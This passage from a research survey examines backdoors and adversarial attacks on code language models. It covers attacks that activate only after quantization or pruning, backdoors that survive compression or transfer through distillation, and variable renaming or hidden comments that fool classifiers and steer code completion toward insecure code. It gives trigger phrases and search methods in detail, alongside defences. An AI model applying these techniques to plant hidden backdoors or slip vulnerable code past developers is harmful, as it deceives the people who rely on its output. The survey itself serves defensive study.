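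This makes it likely, but not certain, that a weight will round as before. About 80% of the stored integers stay the same if the scales do, which was enough. The intervals are also narrower than necessary. On two simpler formats, where the researchers could compute both these intervals and the exact ones, the exact ones were three to four times as wide.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, again as the percentage of programs that CodeQL classified as secure. At full precision, the original model scored 71.5% and every attacked version scored at least 99.7%. The number in a format's name is roughly its bits per weight, and S, M and L indicate how many layers get extra bits. The researchers attacked five formats individually and then all nine with a single model.

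| Format | Attack on this format alone | One attack on all nine | HumanEval, attack on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 19.9% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Q3_K_S | not tested | 11.3% | 33.5% |
| Q3_K_M | 13.5% | 27.3% | 36.9% |
| Q3_K_L | not tested | 25.0% | 36.3% |
| Q4_K_S | not tested | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 20.0% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| Q5_K_S | not tested | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| Q5_K_M | 17.9% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
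| Q6_K | 19.0% | 30.8% | 38.9% |

The largest gap, 88.7 points, was for Q3_K_S. Using more bits gave little protection, since the attack on Q6_K alone was about as effective as the one on Q2_K. Targeting all nine formats together weakened the attack in each of the five formats that allow a comparison, but even the safest result, 44.4% for Q4_K_S, was far below the original model's score. Except at 2 and 3 bits, the harmful versions solved about as many HumanEval problems as the original, which scored 37.9%.

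Because k-quants take more computation, someone other than the model's publisher often converts the model and uploads the result. A volunteer could therefore spread the harmful version without knowing it, and the people who download it may never look at the full-precision model.

*Mind the Gap* found that the attack partly carried over to two other quantization methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Security fell from 88.4% to 13.0% under HQQ and from 96.0% to 42.6% under GPTQ, which uses sample data to choose the rounding. An attack to make the model mention McDonald's worked in only about 1% of answers under either method. Insecure code may survive imprecise rounding better because the model already tends to write it, whereas mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers is a new behavior.

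*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) extended the threat to GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF I-quants, all of which use sample data. In all three, one very large weight can cause the others in its block to round to zero, and the attack exploits this. In the 4-bit version of the earlier example, raising the 1.27 weight to 6 widens the gap between levels to about 0.86, so both 0.10 and −0.42 round to zero. The attacker places such outliers in the parts of the model that they want quantization to erase.

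### Pruning away the repair

An attacker who can predict which weights pruning will remove can also exploit pruning. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) put the harmful behaviour into weights that pruning is likely to keep. They then repair the model by changing only a few percent of its weights, chosen from those that pruning is most likely to remove. The repair cancels out the harmful behaviour in the full model until the user prunes the model and removes the repair.

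The attacker does not know which pruning method the user will choose, but the common methods rank weights in similar ways. Magnitude pruning goes by absolute value alone. Wanda multiplies that value by the size of the signal the weight usually receives, so a small weight on a strong signal may survive:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

SparseGPT uses a related score, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. The researchers calculated Wanda scores on the original model and tested the attack against all three methods. Users of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, can easily apply these methods. In most cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the repaired weights.

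The attacks trained models to comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or mention McDonald's, and none involved code. HumanEval was only one of five tests showing that the attacked models kept their ordinary abilities. The closest evidence for code is therefore how well these other attacks worked. An attacked Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning and 93.0% after Wanda removed half its weights, compared with 22.0% for an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B pruned the same way. Mentions of McDonald's rose from 0.1% to 99.5%.

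SparseGPT was harder to exploit, probably because its adjustments preserve some of the repair. When it removed 20% of the weights from an attacked Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% of answers mentioned McDonald's, compared with 63.5% with Wanda. Quantizing a pruned model made little difference to the attack.

SparseGPT and Wanda both need calibration data, a sample of text used to estimate which weights matter. The researchers replaced the ordinary text with harmful requests and refusals. When SparseGPT removed half the weights, this change cut compliance with harmful requests from 36–89%, depending on the model, to less than 4%. It also lowered scores on the five ability tests by an average of 3.6 points. With Wanda, compliance stayed between 87% and 93%.

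Another defence keeps the weights the attacker repaired and prunes only the others. With exact knowledge of which weights were repaired, this reduced compliance under Wanda to between 1% and 14%. Real users would have to identify those weights from the attacked model's own scores, which would still leave compliance at 36% to 75%.

Tuning the pruned Qwen model on a mix of general instructions and refusals worked much better. Compliance fell almost to zero after five training steps, and general ability improved. Tuning on general instructions alone left the attack in place. Both this defence and the special calibration data require the user to know what kind of harm to expect. For a code generator, the obvious harm to expect is insecure code, and examples like SafeCoder's would be the natural training data, but the experiments did not test this.

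### Testing the file that will run

The most direct defence is to test the compressed model. In the 2024 code experiment, running the same security prompts through each model before and after quantization would have exposed every attack. Quantization lowered the security scores of attacked models by at least 53 points, but those of unattacked models by at most 11 (for StarCoder-1B in FP4) and usually by much less.

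A team needs time to generate and scan a few thousand programs for each format it uses, because an attacker may have targeted only one. The prompts also need to cover more than the four weaknesses in that experiment, since the team would not know which ones a real attacker had chosen. An attacker could also settle for a smaller gap that looks like ordinary quantization damage.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a malicious adapter that becomes active only when a user attaches it to a quantized version of a trusted base model. Its weight statistics resemble those of a harmless adapter, so scanning the file is unlikely to detect it. The paper's defence runs the adapter on both the full-precision base and the exact quantized base that the user will deploy, and looks for new errors.

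Comparing the original and compressed models fails if the attacker also adds an ordinary trigger, because a tester would need to both run the right format and find the trigger. *AGENTQ* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. In one test on a 9-billion-parameter model, a trigger hidden in a tool's output activated the payload in all 30 trials on the quantized model. The trigger never activated it at full precision, and the quantized model behaved normally in all 30 trials without the trigger. The agent may read the trigger in a file or on a web page, so no one has to type it into the prompt.

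### Moving the weights before they round

A user can also disturb the weights slightly before quantizing them, most simply by adding random noise. Egashira and colleagues tested this on the attacked Phi-2 with 8-bit quantization. The noise level in the table is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight.

| Noise level | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | HumanEval, quantized |
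|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% |

At 0.001, the noise removed the attack and improved the quantized model's programming ability. The harm probably depends on a precise pattern of rounding, which the noise disrupts. For example, a weight that the repair moved to 0.1049 still rounds down to 0.10. After random shifts of about 0.001, nearly half of such weights round up to 0.11 instead, so on average the rounded model stays closer to the repaired one.

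Adding noise takes almost no computation, but the right amount varies by model. In the GGUF experiments, Qwen2.5-3B needed a noise level of 0.001. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 made the model noticeably less capable. On Phi-2, a tenth of the right amount leaves most of the attack in place, and ten times the right amount ruins the model. A user has to try several levels and test each result for both security and capability.

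Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replace the random shift with a calculated one. Their method, QVec, quantizes the model once, measures how far each weight moved, and pushes the weight in the opposite direction before quantizing again:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\big(Q(W) - W\big)$$

Here $Q(W)$ is the quantized model and $\alpha$ sets how far QVec shifts the weights before quantization. A weight of 0.104 normally rounds to 0.10, which changes it by −0.004. With $\alpha = 0.3$, QVec first raises it to 0.1052, which rounds to 0.11. A weight of 0.101 becomes 0.1013 and still rounds to 0.10. The method therefore only changes how weights round if they are near the edge of their rounding interval, which is where the attacker's repair tends to push them.

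Yang and colleagues tested QVec on code with StarCoder-1B, using the 2024 attack. The table shows the percentage of secure programs, with HumanEval scores in brackets.

| Format | Attacked, full precision | Quantized, no defence | With noise of 0.001 | With QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 49.0% (11.1%) | 2.7% (13.7%) | 48.4% (11.2%) | 77.0% (11.3%) |
| FP4 | 76.8% (11.7%) | 3.4% (11.4%) | 66.9% (10.6%) | 90.0% (11.7%) |
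| NF4 | 79.7% (11.4%) | 4.7% (13.9%) | 63.9% (11.3%) | 88.8% (10.6%) |

As expected, QVec made the quantized models more secure than the full-precision ones, because it pushes weights away from the harmful version and past the point where the repair stopped. With noise, the quantized models were nearly as secure as the full-precision model at 8 bits but scored 10 to 16 points lower at 4 bits.

The attack in this experiment was not very well hidden, and a careful user might have rejected the model before quantizing it. At full precision, the model prepared for 8-bit quantization wrote secure code only 49% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the original StarCoder-1B in the 2024 paper. The prepared model's HumanEval score was also lower than the original's 14.9%.

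Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult. QVec's procedure tries several values, discards those that reduce accuracy too much, and picks the remaining one with the lowest attack success. Measuring attack success requires knowing what the attack does, but the paper assumes a defender who does not. In *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.3 stopped most attacks on general-purpose models but lowered their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 5 to 11 points. Tests on StarCoder-1B could not have shown such a loss, because the model scores about 25% on MMLU with or without a defence, no better than guessing among four answers.

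### Restoring what quantization changed

ReQOR leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a small correction to their output. The defender runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model and feeds the signals that reach each layer to both the full-precision and the quantized version of that layer. The outputs differ mainly in a few directions. ReQOR restores the full-precision result in those directions:

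$$f(z) = f_Q(z) + \big(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\big)P$$

Here $z$ is the input to the layer, $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the layer's full-precision and quantized versions, and $P$ keeps only the chosen directions. The correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter, but the defender calculates it directly instead of training it. After calculating the correction, the defender no longer needs the full-precision weights.

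Seo and colleagues compared defences on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One newer attack they tested, from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), trains the model to widen the gap in probability between harmful and harmless answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, this attack put the target word into 76% of the quantized model's answers, compared with 22% for the 2024 method. They also tested the outlier attack, which was the hardest to stop. The table gives averages over the eight cases in which the outlier attack succeeded.

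| Defence | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 0.3% | 64.0% |

QuantGuard, another defence from 2026, uses training to decide whether to round each weight up or down. It worked about as well as ReQOR against most of the older attacks. It has no effect here, probably because the outliers distort the quantization levels, so rounding either way is wrong. Small random shifts fail for much the same reason, since a weight far from the edge of a very wide interval still rounds to zero.

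With 32 directions per layer, ReQOR increased the average memory use of the quantized models from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. Restoring every observed direction took 4.90 GiB, about half the size of the full-precision models, which loses much of the memory saving from quantization. The 32-direction version is more practical, though some attacks succeeded more often against it. FlipGuard, which alters the weights with the largest rounding errors, needs no extra memory but left attack success as high as 33% in one setting.

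ReQOR's tests covered unwanted advertising, needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests, but not vulnerable code. The method treats the full-precision model's behaviour as correct, so it would restore any backdoor already active in that model. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed so that the harmful change does not show on harmless prompts. The attack in *AGENTQ*, where quantized agents misbehave only when a trigger is present, may be of this kind.

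## What compression does to a backdoor that is already there

People choose compression methods that preserve a model's behaviour, and a backdoor is part of that behaviour. A team that downloads a poisoned model and compresses it may therefore leave the backdoor intact, even though most published backdoor attacks do not account for compression.

### A database backdoor at three levels of precision

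Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, tested this on code generators. They used LoRA to tune Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B to turn English questions into SQL queries. Llama-2-7B is a general-purpose model, and CodeLlama-7B is the same model after further training on code. In half of the 62,861 training examples, they put the phrase "Would it be within your Purview to UNEARTH" before the question and added a `DROP TABLE` command, which deletes the table, after the correct query.

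They then loaded each tuned model at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, and gave it 1,024 questions containing the trigger. ASR here is the share of outputs that contain the word DROP. Models tuned on clean data never produced that word. The table's last two columns show how much the parts of the models' queries overlapped with those of the correct queries on 1,024 ordinary questions.

| Model | Precision | ASR | Query overlap, poisoned model | Query overlap, clean model |
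|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Full | 26.46% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8 bits | 27.83% | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 bits | 23.73% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Full | 78.52% | 69.9% | 51.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8 bits | 76.46% | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 4 bits | 56.45% | 73.8% | 72.0% |

Quantization made little difference to the backdoor in Llama-2. The three rates are within about four points of each other, and their order changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different split of the data. In CodeLlama, the rate fell by 20 points between 8 and 4 bits, and by a similar amount in the repeat, but the 4-bit model still generated commands to delete the table for more than half of the triggered questions.

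### Backdoors that nearly fire

The models in this experiment always chose the most probable next token. Suppose that, at the end of a query, a model assigns a 55% probability to stopping and 45% to starting a `DROP` command. It will stop every time, and the attack will count as a failure in the ASR. At temperature 1, the same model would start the command in 45% of its answers. Hussain and colleagues call such a backdoor a lurking trojan, and point out that a slightly different input or a little more poisoned training could activate it.

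To detect these cases, they add up the probability of the payload's tokens over the whole output:

$$\text{payload signal} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in T_P} p_t^{(k)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of tokens generated, $p_t^{(k)}$ is the probability of token $t$ at step $k$, and $T_P$ contains the payload tokens, in this case the two pieces "D" and "ROP". In the example above, the last step alone contributes 0.45. An output that contains "DROP" usually scores between 1 and 2, because each piece has a high probability when the model produces it.

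The sum can reach 0.5 even when the model is never close to producing the payload, for example when the probability is 0.5% at each of 100 steps. The highest probability at any single step would better separate this case from one where the model does come close.

In both models, the average signal fell as precision decreased, and CodeLlama's fell most sharply between 8 and 4 bits. But CodeLlama's median signal rose at 4 bits. More than half of the triggered questions still produced the payload, so the median probably describes a successful attack. The backdoor therefore seems to have remained strong where it still worked. The published results combine successful and failed attacks and do not show how many of the failures nearly succeeded.

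A team testing a quantized model should therefore sample several answers to each prompt at a realistic temperature, or examine the probabilities directly.

### Signs of an unstable model

The drop in CodeLlama's ASR may be due more to poor fine-tuning than to quantization. Training lasted 200 steps of 128 examples, only about 40% of the training set, and CodeLlama had not learned the task well by then. The version tuned on clean data answered a question about when a politician was first elected with "1993" instead of a query. Its query overlap rose from 51.2% to 72.0% at 4 bits, whereas quantization normally leaves a model's ability unchanged or slightly worse. Hussain and colleagues suggest that lower precision made the model's behaviour less variable, which improved its queries and weakened the backdoor.

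In one run, the poisoned CodeLlama produced the payload even without the trigger, for about 33% of ordinary questions at full precision and 8 bits and about 20% at 4 bits. If these figures come from the same models as the ASRs in the table, the trigger raised the payload rate by about 45 points at full precision and 36 points at 4 bits. Most of the 22-point fall in ASR would then come from the model producing fewer `DROP` commands overall, and the rest from a weaker response to the trigger. Llama-2 produced the payload for under 1% of ordinary questions at every precision in one run, and in another its rate rose from about 3% to 11% at 4 bits.

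In a further test, the researchers quantized the base models before tuning them on the poisoned data, then ran the tuned models at full precision. CodeLlama's ASR was 31.35% after tuning at 8 bits and 31.93% after tuning at 4 bits, compared with 78.52% without quantization. Llama-2's rose to 36.52% at 8 bits and fell to 11.72% at 4 bits. The backdoor did not exist yet when the models were quantized, so any effect of quantization must have been on how well the models learned it. Each setting also required a new training run, and with so few runs, differences this large could come partly from chance.

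### Other backdoors after rounding

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) ran a second test on code models in *CROW*. They tuned CodeLlama-Instruct on about 52,000 general instructions, 500 of them poisoned, so that the trigger word "BadMagic" made it insert `print("pwned")` into Python programs. This payload is harmless, but it shows that an attacker could insert a line of their choice. The table shows the ASR on HumanEval programming problems after different attempts to remove the backdoor.

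| Model | No defence | 4-bit quantization | Pruning by weight size | Tuning on 100 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 63.41% | 33.33% | 33.02% | 3.07% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 72.97% | 73.53% | 72.41% | 9.92% |

Quantization halved the attack success rate on the smaller model but did not change it on the larger 13B model. CodeLlama-7B lost part of its backdoor at 4 bits in both studies, despite the different tasks and triggers, so the effect may be real for that model, but the 13B result shows that it can't be assumed for other models.

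The same study found equally mixed results on text. For one set of five attacks that made models insult their users, 4-bit quantization cut the average attack success rate from 33.15% to 15.8% on Llama-2-7B but raised it from 53.33% to 56.02% on Mistral-7B.

Work on other kinds of model gives little more support for quantization as a defence. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planted backdoors in models that interpret images by editing their weights. Quantization either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. One backdoor in PaliGemma, a model used here to read text in images, still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but only 39% of the model's ordinary answers matched the unedited version's. Unedited models worked at both precisions, so a team that sees a model collapse after routine quantization has a reason to suspect tampering.

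The clearest apparent case of compression removing a backdoor is in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). No model produced the exact payload after 4-bit rounding, but only three of the six models in the main comparison had produced it before. The experiment also used one scale for each weight matrix instead of one for each small block, so if a few weights were very large, rounding could have damaged the model enough to disable the backdoor. The paper warns that the result does not show that the models remained useful.

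Quantization may also make a backdoor harder to find. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), which did not test code models, backdoors kept an ASR above 90% at every precision, while detections fell from two out of ten at full precision to none at 8 bits. Two detections are too few to measure how much quantization weakens detection, but the drop is a reason to scan a model both before and after compressing it.

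### What a student learns from a poisoned teacher

A distilled student has new weights, so it can inherit a backdoor only through the teacher's answers. There appears to be no published test of whether a small code model inherits a backdoor from a poisoned teacher. The closest work is Chen and colleagues' search for natural triggers in a model distilled from GPT-3.5, an unpoisoned teacher.

The best evidence comes from experiments on ordinary text rather than code. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teacher models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to refuse any request containing the string "tq". They then used 3,000 prompts to distill each teacher into a student of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. When none of these prompts contained the trigger, the backdoor did not transfer in any of the three model families, because the teacher produced no triggered refusals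 for the student to learn from.

The researchers then added the trigger to 150 of the prompts, or 5%. To check that a student had learned the trigger itself, and not just to refuse any odd request, they also tested six other strings, such as "zx". Their measure of selectivity is

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with the trigger and $C_j$ is the rate with the $j$-th other string. They also trained students without a teacher, on the same prompts with human-written answers and the fixed refusal for triggered prompts. The table gives averages over three runs, with selectivity in percentage points.

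| Student | Place of the trigger | Teacher's refusals with trigger | Student's refusals with trigger | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Random | 96.3% | 16.1% | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | End | 99.5% | 95.0% | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random | 99.5% | 47.4% | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | End | 100% | 96.9% | 91.0 | 88.6 |
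| Gemma 3 1B | Random | 99.9% | 79.2% | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | End | 99.7% | 97.4% | 80.5 | 77.1 |

When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from the 150 poisoned examples alone as from a poisoned teacher. The Qwen student needed the poisoned teacher, and even with it, 60 triggered prompts were too few. Students could also learn a narrower backdoor than their teachers had. The Gemma teachers often refused when "tq" appeared in the middle of a prompt, but students trained with "tq" at the end rarely did.

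Checking the teacher is therefore not enough. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) reports the same problem in image classifiers, where manipulated training images gave a student a backdoor even though its teacher was clean.

An attacker can also choose triggers that are likely to appear in the distillation data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) builds a trigger from several individually common words. The teacher visibly misbehaves only when the words occur together, but the student can learn the backdoor from the teacher's answers to prompts containing one of them. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) uses a practice student model to find triggers that transfer well.

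These findings suggest that the risk for code models depends on the type of trigger. If a team distils a vulnerability classifier on public code, that code is unlikely to contain an attacker's odd variable name. But the poisoned code generators described earlier respond to ordinary tasks, such as writing a Flask download route, or to a common formatting style. A large set of programming prompts will contain some of these triggers by chance, and the teacher will answer with vulnerable code. Such a backdoor should transfer more easily than one triggered by a rare string, though nobody seems to have tested this.

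### Pruning and clean fine-tuning

A model's smallest weights may have nothing to do with its backdoor, and pruning them helped only the 7B model in Min and colleagues' tests. In fine-pruning, the defender instead runs clean examples through the model, removes the neurons that are least active, and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) explains why the method needs both pruning and fine-tuning. Clean examples barely activate a backdoor's neurons, so fine-tuning alone hardly changes those neurons. Pruning removes them, so an attacker who wants the backdoor to survive must put it in neurons that ordinary inputs also use, which fine-tuning can change.

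Results for code generators have varied with the amount of clean code used for fine-tuning. Aghakhani and colleagues removed 4% of the feed-forward neurons from their poisoned 350-million-parameter CodeGen, then fine-tuned it for ten passes over 10,000 clean Python files. For the Flask download route, the share of prompts that produced the unsafe call at least once in ten tries fell from 80% to 55% for the undisguised attack, from 77.5% to 52.5% for COVERT, and from 55% to 25% for TrojanPuzzle. The rate before any poisoning was 12.5%. When ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned, the rates for the first two attacks fell only to 65% and 67.5%.

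*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) reports more success on the same size of CodeGen with 3 GB of clean code. Its attacks use a licence notice as the trigger. Some copy a word from the notice into the unsafe call, as TrojanPuzzle does with an import line. Others teach the model to translate one word into another, such as "txt" into "file", so the notice and the call need not share a word. The table again shows the share of prompts for which at least one of ten completions was insecure.

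| Weakness | Attack | Before | After pruning 4% and tuning | After pruning 8% and tuning | Same 8% model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Copied word | 84% | 29% | 27% | 23% |
| Weak password hashing (CWE-916) | Copied word | 91% | 48% | 39% | 3% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Translated word | 86% | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Weak encryption (CWE-327) | Translated word | 79% | 25% | 23% | 23% |
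| Skipped certificate checks (CWE-295) | Translated word | 43% | 16% | 19% | 12% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | Translated word | 79% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Most of the backdoors fell to about the model's ordinary error rate, though the password-hashing backdoor partly survived. The model's general coding ability did not suffer. Weakening the backdoors this way requires clean data. The researchers had originally tuned the model on about 3 GB of code, and a team with that much trusted code could instead use it to tune an unpoisoned base model, if one is available.

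Most of the improvement in these tests probably comes from fine-tuning, since pruning 8% of the neurons helped little more than pruning 4%. Min and colleagues also removed most of the CodeLlama backdoor by fine-tuning alone on just 100 clean examples. Fine-tuning on clean examples did much less against Tran and colleagues' formatting backdoor, perhaps because they had planted it with thousands of poisoned examples, compared with 500 for CodeLlama.

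A backdoor in a pre-trained model can be harder to remove. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) reports that pruning half the neurons in part of the last decoder layer before clean fine-tuning gave only partial protection.

The tuning method also affects whether a backdoor survives. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), a backdoor in a BERT film-review classifier still worked 99.7% of the time after LoRA tuning on clean data. A modified form of LoRA designed to remove backdoors cut this to 7.5%. Min and colleagues' defence also uses LoRA but adds a penalty for abrupt changes between layers. It reduced the ASR to 0.87% on CodeLlama-7B and 2.99% on the 13B model. A team can therefore clean a model by training a small share of its parameters, but ordinary LoRA tuning on clean data may leave the backdoor in place.

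## Misleading a code model through its input

An attacker who cannot alter a model's training data, weights or adapter can still mislead the model by changing the code it reads. This attack needs no backdoor and works because code models often respond differently to two programs that do the same thing.

### Changes that a compiler and a reviewer accept

An adversarial example must not change what the program does, but even renaming a variable can do so, for instance if the new name is already used in the function. ALERT, the attack Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) present in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, therefore renames only variables that the function itself defines and chooses new names that do not already appear in it.

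Yang and colleagues also require the changed code to look natural to people. Programmers rely on names to understand a program, and a study they cite found that reviewers on the Eclipse and Mozilla projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken conventions. Someone who wants to get a vulnerable function past both a classifier and a human reviewer therefore needs a believable name. Not every experiment checks whether the changed code looks natural. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that test code models with behaviour-preserving changes, and they call for researchers to measure more often how natural the changed programs look and how many still compile.

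### Renaming a variable until the answer flips

Yang and colleagues illustrate ALERT with a short C function that a vulnerability classifier based on CodeBERT labels correctly:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

The attacker can see the classifier's label and its confidence, but not its parameters. ALERT first ranks the variables by how much the classifier depends on them. It hides each occurrence of a variable $v$ behind a token that means "unknown" and adds up the losses in confidence:

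$$\text{importance}(v) = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}(v)} \big(M(c)[y] - M(c_{-i})[y]\big)$$

Here $M(c)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$ for code $c$, and $c_{-i}$ is the same code with occurrence $i$ hidden. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%. If hiding the first `buffer` lowers this to 74% and hiding the second lowers it to 65%, the importance of `buffer` is 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21. When a function has several variables, the attack starts with the most important. In this function, `offset` belongs to a data structure defined elsewhere, so `buffer` is the only candidate.

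ALERT then finds names that fit the context by having CodeBERT fill in missing tokens. It generates 60 suggestions for each occurrence and keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original, as measured by CodeBERT's internal vectors. It submits the function once with each name and stops as soon as the label changes, which happens here with `queue`. If no name changes the label, ALERT keeps the one that lowered the confidence most and moves on to the next variable.

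This greedy search can miss effective combinations of names, because the best name for one variable may work badly with the best name for another. When the search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of partial renamings, combines pairs, changes some at random, and discards those that lower the model's confidence least. On CodeBERT, the genetic stage raised the attack success rate (ASR) for vulnerability detection from 49.4% to 53.6%.

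An older attack, MHM, picks a variable at random, draws possible replacements at random from a large fixed list, and uses the model's confidence to decide whether to accept the change. For the function above, it replaced `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which also fooled the classifier but would puzzle a reviewer. Four programmers rated changed versions of 100 functions for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 5. ALERT's names scored about 4 and MHM's about 2.

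### How often renaming works

Restricting MHM to ALERT's natural-looking names made it weaker than ALERT. For vulnerability detection on Devign, MHM's ASR was 35.7% on CodeBERT and 55.2% on GraphCodeBERT, compared with 53.6% and 77.0% for ALERT. MHM was the stronger attack in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023), where each attack used its own method of choosing names. The study tested attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART for vulnerability detection, clone detection and code summarization, with 4,000 test programs for each task. An attack on code summarization succeeded if the new summary scored zero on BLEU, which measures shared wording with the reference. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and task.

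| Attack | Change to the program | ASR | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names, chosen by sampling | 57.8% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Random names, most important variable first | 38.8% | 213 |
| ACCENT | Names with similar internal vectors | 36.4% | 160 |
| ALERT | Names that fit the context | 20.3% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | Structural changes, such as swapping loop types or adding dead code | 12.1% | 446 |

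In Du and colleagues' study, ALERT flipped only 4.2% of CodeBERT's correct answers on vulnerability detection, compared with 53.6% in ALERT's own paper. The test sets probably explain most of the gap. Du and colleagues used a Java test suite on which CodeBERT is 98.7% accurate, while the ALERT paper used Devign, on which it was 63.8% accurate. A classifier that does little better than guessing makes many of its correct decisions by a narrow margin. Small changes to the input can flip those decisions, so a high attack success rate on Devign is partly a sign of a weak classifier.

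The effect of renaming also depends on where the name appears. Du and colleagues found that renaming worked best inside `for` and `if` statements when the model was classifying code. When it was summarizing code, changing only the names of the function and its parameters ruined up to 88.8% of CodeBERT's output. Their attack, BeamAttack, therefore groups names by the kind of statement they appear in, tries the most promising group first, and keeps several partial renamings at each step instead of one. Across six datasets, it succeeded more often than ALERT and used fewer queries.

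Other attacks also change the program's structure. CODA (2023) compares the program with similar ones that the model labels differently, and uses the differences to choose both structural changes and new names. In Du's study, random structural changes had an ASR below 1% against a clone detector. GraphCodeAttack guides its changes by looking for code patterns that influence the model's decisions, and averaged a much higher ASR of 84.1% on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT across three tasks, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues.

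The highest success rates for renaming come from GCGS, a search algorithm presented in *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). GCGS tries single renamings first, then combines the most damaging ones, because two renamings that each lower a model's confidence usually lower it further together. On Devign, it flipped 93.2% of CodeBERT's correct answers with an average of 259 queries, compared with 62.4% and 732 queries for ALERT. GCGS would therefore cut the classifier's accuracy from 62% to about 4%. Narrow margins can't fully explain these results, because GCGS also flipped 72.3% of CodeBERT's correct answers on clone detection, where the model was 90% accurate.

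### One comment for every request

A code generator returns a program instead of a label, so researchers have to test what it writes. An attack may make the code fail its unit tests, or leave it working but insecure. The second outcome is more useful to an attacker because the code will still pass the developer's tests. Tessa and colleagues reworded the comments in SVEN's prompts and found that even these small changes had some effect.

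Most early attacks on generators searched for a new change to each prompt. That works for a researcher testing a model, but an attacker rarely knows in advance what a developer will type. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) presents INSEC, an attack that avoids this problem by adding the same short comment to every request. A malicious editor plug-in inserts the comment above the line to be completed just before the request goes to the server, so the comment never appears on the developer's screen.

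In the Flask download route above, the comment "use send_file" made GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct write the unsafe call in 65% of completions. INSEC then kept the function name and replaced the other tokens with non-English characters that mean nothing to a human reader, which raised the rate to 96%.

The search needs only the model's completions. It starts with several kinds of comment, including mentions of the unsafe function's name, claims that the input is already clean, and random text. It maintains a pool of 20 comments, changes some of their tokens at random, and keeps those that lead the model to write the most vulnerable code. Most of the final comments are five tokens long.

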